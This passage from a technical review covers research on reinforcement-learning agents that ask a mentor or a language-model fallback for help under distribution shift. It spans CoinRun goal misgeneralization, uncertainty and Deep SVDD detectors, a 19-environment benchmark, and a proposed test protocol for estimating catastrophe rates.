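In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave the misdirected agent a mentor, a second PPO agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, it took the mentor's action for that step and then resumed control. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

The first five rules tested were based on the agent's preferences among actions. Under one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. The thresholds were percentiles of the same quantity in training levels. All five rules did better than no help, and they did not differ significantly from one another.

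However, the agent asked mostly when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level. The agent may become uncertain only when it reaches the wall and the level doesn't end as usual.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a one-class method that scores each observation by its distance from a learned centre. With raw images, Deep SVDD barely beat the five rules, possibly because the coin covers so few pixels. It did better with features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's network.

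Neither version beat an agent that asked the mentor with a fixed probability on every step. Random asking did significantly better than the five rules and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking does well because the agent asks throughout the level, so the mentor can steer it before it passes the coin. The agent also asked throughout the level when it used Deep SVDD on its features, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those questions and the coin.

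To measure the room for improvement, the researchers trained two more networks on the test levels to decide when to ask. Designers normally couldn't do this because they don't have the test conditions in advance. Both networks far outperformed every other method, and even the mentor playing alone.

The two networks had learned different strategies. The one that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

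Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. During training, the wall predicted the reward as well as the coin did, so the agent could succeed without encoding the coin. A detector that uses only those features cannot recover information that they omit, just as the robot cannot detect wax from roughness and gloss.

The evidence is indirect, because a network trained for reward may ignore information that is present but hard to use. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by training a small classifier to locate the coin from the agent's features. The ledge strategy still shows that an agent can ask questions at useful times without recognising what has changed.

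### Handing over for the rest of the level

Plaut summarises a follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), which was still under submission. In it, once the agent has asked, the mentor keeps control until the end of the level. Plaut is most interested in high-stakes applications, where a mentor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty. The random baseline also differs. The agent decides at the start of each level whether to hand over, so the baseline's average return lies on a straight line between the agent's and the mentor's.

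Two simple rules did best. Under MaxProb, the agent asks when its highest action probability falls below a threshold. Under the other, which Plaut calls Heuristic, it asks with a fixed probability on every step. Ensembles and Deep SVDD did not beat the random baseline. Plaut thinks this is because the change is subtle, since only a small coin moves.

The per-step rule works because unsolved levels last longer. Suppose the agent asks for help with probability 0.002 per step. If it happens to hit the coin after 100 steps, the probability that it has asked by then is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. If it misses the coin and is still at the wall after 1,000 steps, the probability is about 86%. Most of the help therefore goes to levels that the agent is failing to solve, even though the rule does not detect unfamiliar states.

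The new handover arrangement may explain why MaxProb improved. In the 2024 experiment, an agent that asked for help at the wall received only one step of advice, whereas now a mentor takes over and can go back for the coin.

Plaut points out that the per-step rule succeeds only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall instead killed the agent on step 100, asking for help with a probability of 0.002 per step would bring in the mentor in time in only 18% of the levels where the agent misses the coin. Handing over a random 18% of levels at the start would work equally well. To prevent 99% of these deaths, the agent would have to ask for help with a probability of about 0.045 per step, and it would then play only about 21 of the first 100 steps itself. MaxProb would prevent very few of these deaths if it triggers mainly at the wall.

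Plaut proposes changing CoinRun so that the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. Without that experiment, the ranking of these methods is evidence about efficiency rather than safety. The efficiency gains are also moderate. Average returns range from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so the agent got the coin in about four out of five levels without help.

### Results from 19 environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same pattern appears elsewhere by comparing 23 methods in 3 grid worlds, 11 video games (including CoinRun) and 5 robot-arm tasks. After mastering its training tasks, the agent faced different ones with a mentor it had never worked with. It could take control back from the mentor at any step.

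Danesh and colleagues subtract a penalty for help from the agent's return instead of plotting return against the ask-for-help percentage. The penalty for each step under the mentor is α times the mentor's average reward per step. Suppose the mentor earns 10 in 100 steps, or 0.1 per step, and α = 0.5. An agent that earns 8 with 20 steps under the mentor scores 8 − 20 × 0.05 = 7. The mentor alone would score 5, and an agent that earned 6 without help would score 6. The final measure is the area under the curve of this score as α rises to 1. It doesn't count catastrophes separately, so a fatal error lowers it only through the reward lost in that episode.

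No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and deciding at random at each step whether to ask beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, so Deep SVDD's weakness is not limited to CoinRun.

Danesh and colleagues also tested a way to choose thresholds without access to the test tasks. They trained a weaker agent on a few training tasks and let the original agent act as its mentor. They then chose the threshold that worked best for this pair on the full set of training tasks. Choosing the threshold with perfect knowledge of the test results made little difference in most environments, but it did in CoinRun. They left out environments where they couldn't create a suitable weaker agent, and the procedure worked poorly in many of those.

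Better thresholds would therefore help little in most of these environments. A network trained on the test tasks to decide when to ask did substantially better than the existing methods in 10 of the 19 environments. Such networks also did better in 15 environments when their input included the raw observations, rather than only the agent's features or action probabilities. This fits the finding that the CoinRun agent's features leave out the coin.

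### When the quality of the fallback decides the result

The mentors in these experiments were competent at the test tasks. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) used language models of widely varying competence as the fallback. The task was FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and falling into a hole ends the episode.

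The agent measures its uncertainty by running its policy network 100 times, each time with a random 20% of its units switched off. If the total uncertainty in the resulting action probabilities is high enough, a language model chooses the action. The model's prompt gives the positions of the agent and the goal, the contents of nearby squares, and the action the agent's policy proposes.

On maps of the same size as in training, falling back on a language model did not clearly help, and a poor model could make a competent agent worse. The agent reached the goal on 79% of 8 × 8 maps by itself and on 71% to 79% with a language model. The lowest figure came from a model with 3 billion parameters, which overruled the policy more often than the others did.

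An agent trained on 8 × 8 maps almost never reached the goal by itself when moved to smaller ones. With help from a 32- or 72-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 95% of 4 × 4 maps, but with a 7-billion-parameter model it never succeeded.

The uncertainty test cannot explain this difference. It called the language model on every step in all of these runs, so the experiment in effect compared fallbacks. Monteiro and colleagues credit the combination of policy and language model, because language models alone had scored near zero on test maps. But those maps were the original sizes, so the study lacks the obvious comparison with a language model alone on the small maps.

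Average reward also does not show a difference in safety. On 4 × 4 maps, the agent succeeded 37% of the time with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and never with the 7-billion-parameter one. But with the larger model, every episode lasted 61 steps, so the agent seems to have wandered without falling. With the smaller model, episodes averaged only 7 steps, so nearly all the failures must have been falls. If falls were irreparable, the larger model would be the safer fallback, even though the agent earned no reward with it.

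### A test protocol

None of these experiments shows how errors in measured distance affect safety, because none compares the detectors' scores with a known true distance. The procedure proposed below makes that comparison. It starts in a small simulation, where the designers can calculate the true distance, and introduces the real detector only after they know the effects of errors of a given size.

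1. Build an environment with known distances. For example, the delivery robot meets floors with random roughness and gloss, and the mentor drives on below some gloss limit and turns back above it. A wrong action lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.1 times the distance between the floor's gloss and the limit. Local generalization then holds with *L* = 0.1.
2. Run Algorithm 2 with exact distances. Record the damage, the number of questions, and every step on which the default algorithm proposes the wrong action.
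3. Plant one kind of error at a time, in several sizes. Halve the distances, subtract a fixed amount, add a fixed amount, or make the detector ignore the proposed action. Also plant the same number of misses in two ways, first at random and then only on steps where the proposal is wrong.
4. Compare the damage and the questions with the limits derived earlier for each error.
5. Put the real detector into the same environment. Compare its distances with the true ones, separately for right and wrong proposals, then measure the damage and the questions again.
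6. Repeat the test with the real detector in a realistic simulator, with the actual fallback and with changes that nobody used to build or calibrate the detector.

In the small environment, the designers know each action's chance of avoiding catastrophe, so they can add up how far the robot's choices fall short of the mentor's without waiting for accidents. If the total is 0.01 per run, measuring it to within about 10% by counting accidents would take roughly 10,000 runs.

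The predictions in step 4 are upper bounds, so average damage above one of them points to a programming error or a broken assumption. Damage far below it is normal, because many mistakes happen close to the gloss limit and do almost no harm. The designers should therefore also run a harsher version of the test, in which the floors the default algorithm gets wrong are far from the gloss limit. Otherwise a harmful detector could pass just because its mistakes happened close to that limit.

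The effect of run length also needs testing, because fixed errors and noise both matter more in longer runs. If damage rises as the store grows, a short trial will underestimate the risk.

The planted errors in step 5 provide a baseline for judging the real detector. Suppose the detector misses 1% of unfamiliar floors, and its misses cause ten times as much damage as random misses at the same rate. The detector's misses probably coincide with the default algorithm's mistakes, which the designers can check in the record of wrong proposals.

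For step 6, the designers need four agents for comparison: one that never asks for help, one that always asks, one that asks at random on each step, and one that hands over at random at the start of an episode. All should face the same episodes, and both random agents should match the detector's ask-for-help percentage. At least some of the changes should make pursuing the wrong goal fatal. After each catastrophe, the designers can replay the episode, as Haider and colleagues did, to find the last moment when the fallback would have prevented it. They should also replay episodes in which the fallback took over, but without the fallback, to find any accidents it caused.

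Measuring the rate of rare catastrophes requires many episodes. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a single catastrophe. The designers need about 2,300 episodes per agent to distinguish reliably between rates of 1% and 2%, though testing both agents on the same episodes can reduce this number.

The clearest evidence against deployment would be that the detector prevents no more catastrophes than asking for help at random equally often. A higher average return would not make up for that. Designers should also reject the system if the upper confidence limit on its catastrophe rate exceeds the risk they agreed to accept, even if no catastrophe occurred in the test.

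Designers should apply these criteria to each kind of change separately. The nearest-neighbour detector on the robot arm gave timely alarms in 52% of critical episodes when averaged over the five changes, but in only 10% when the box was too heavy. If heavy boxes can turn up in use, designers should judge the detector by the 10% figure. Late alarms might justify another test with a faster detector or a fallback that needs less time. If the replays show that the fallback causes accidents, designers have to replace it before they adjust the threshold, because a lower threshold would trigger it more often.
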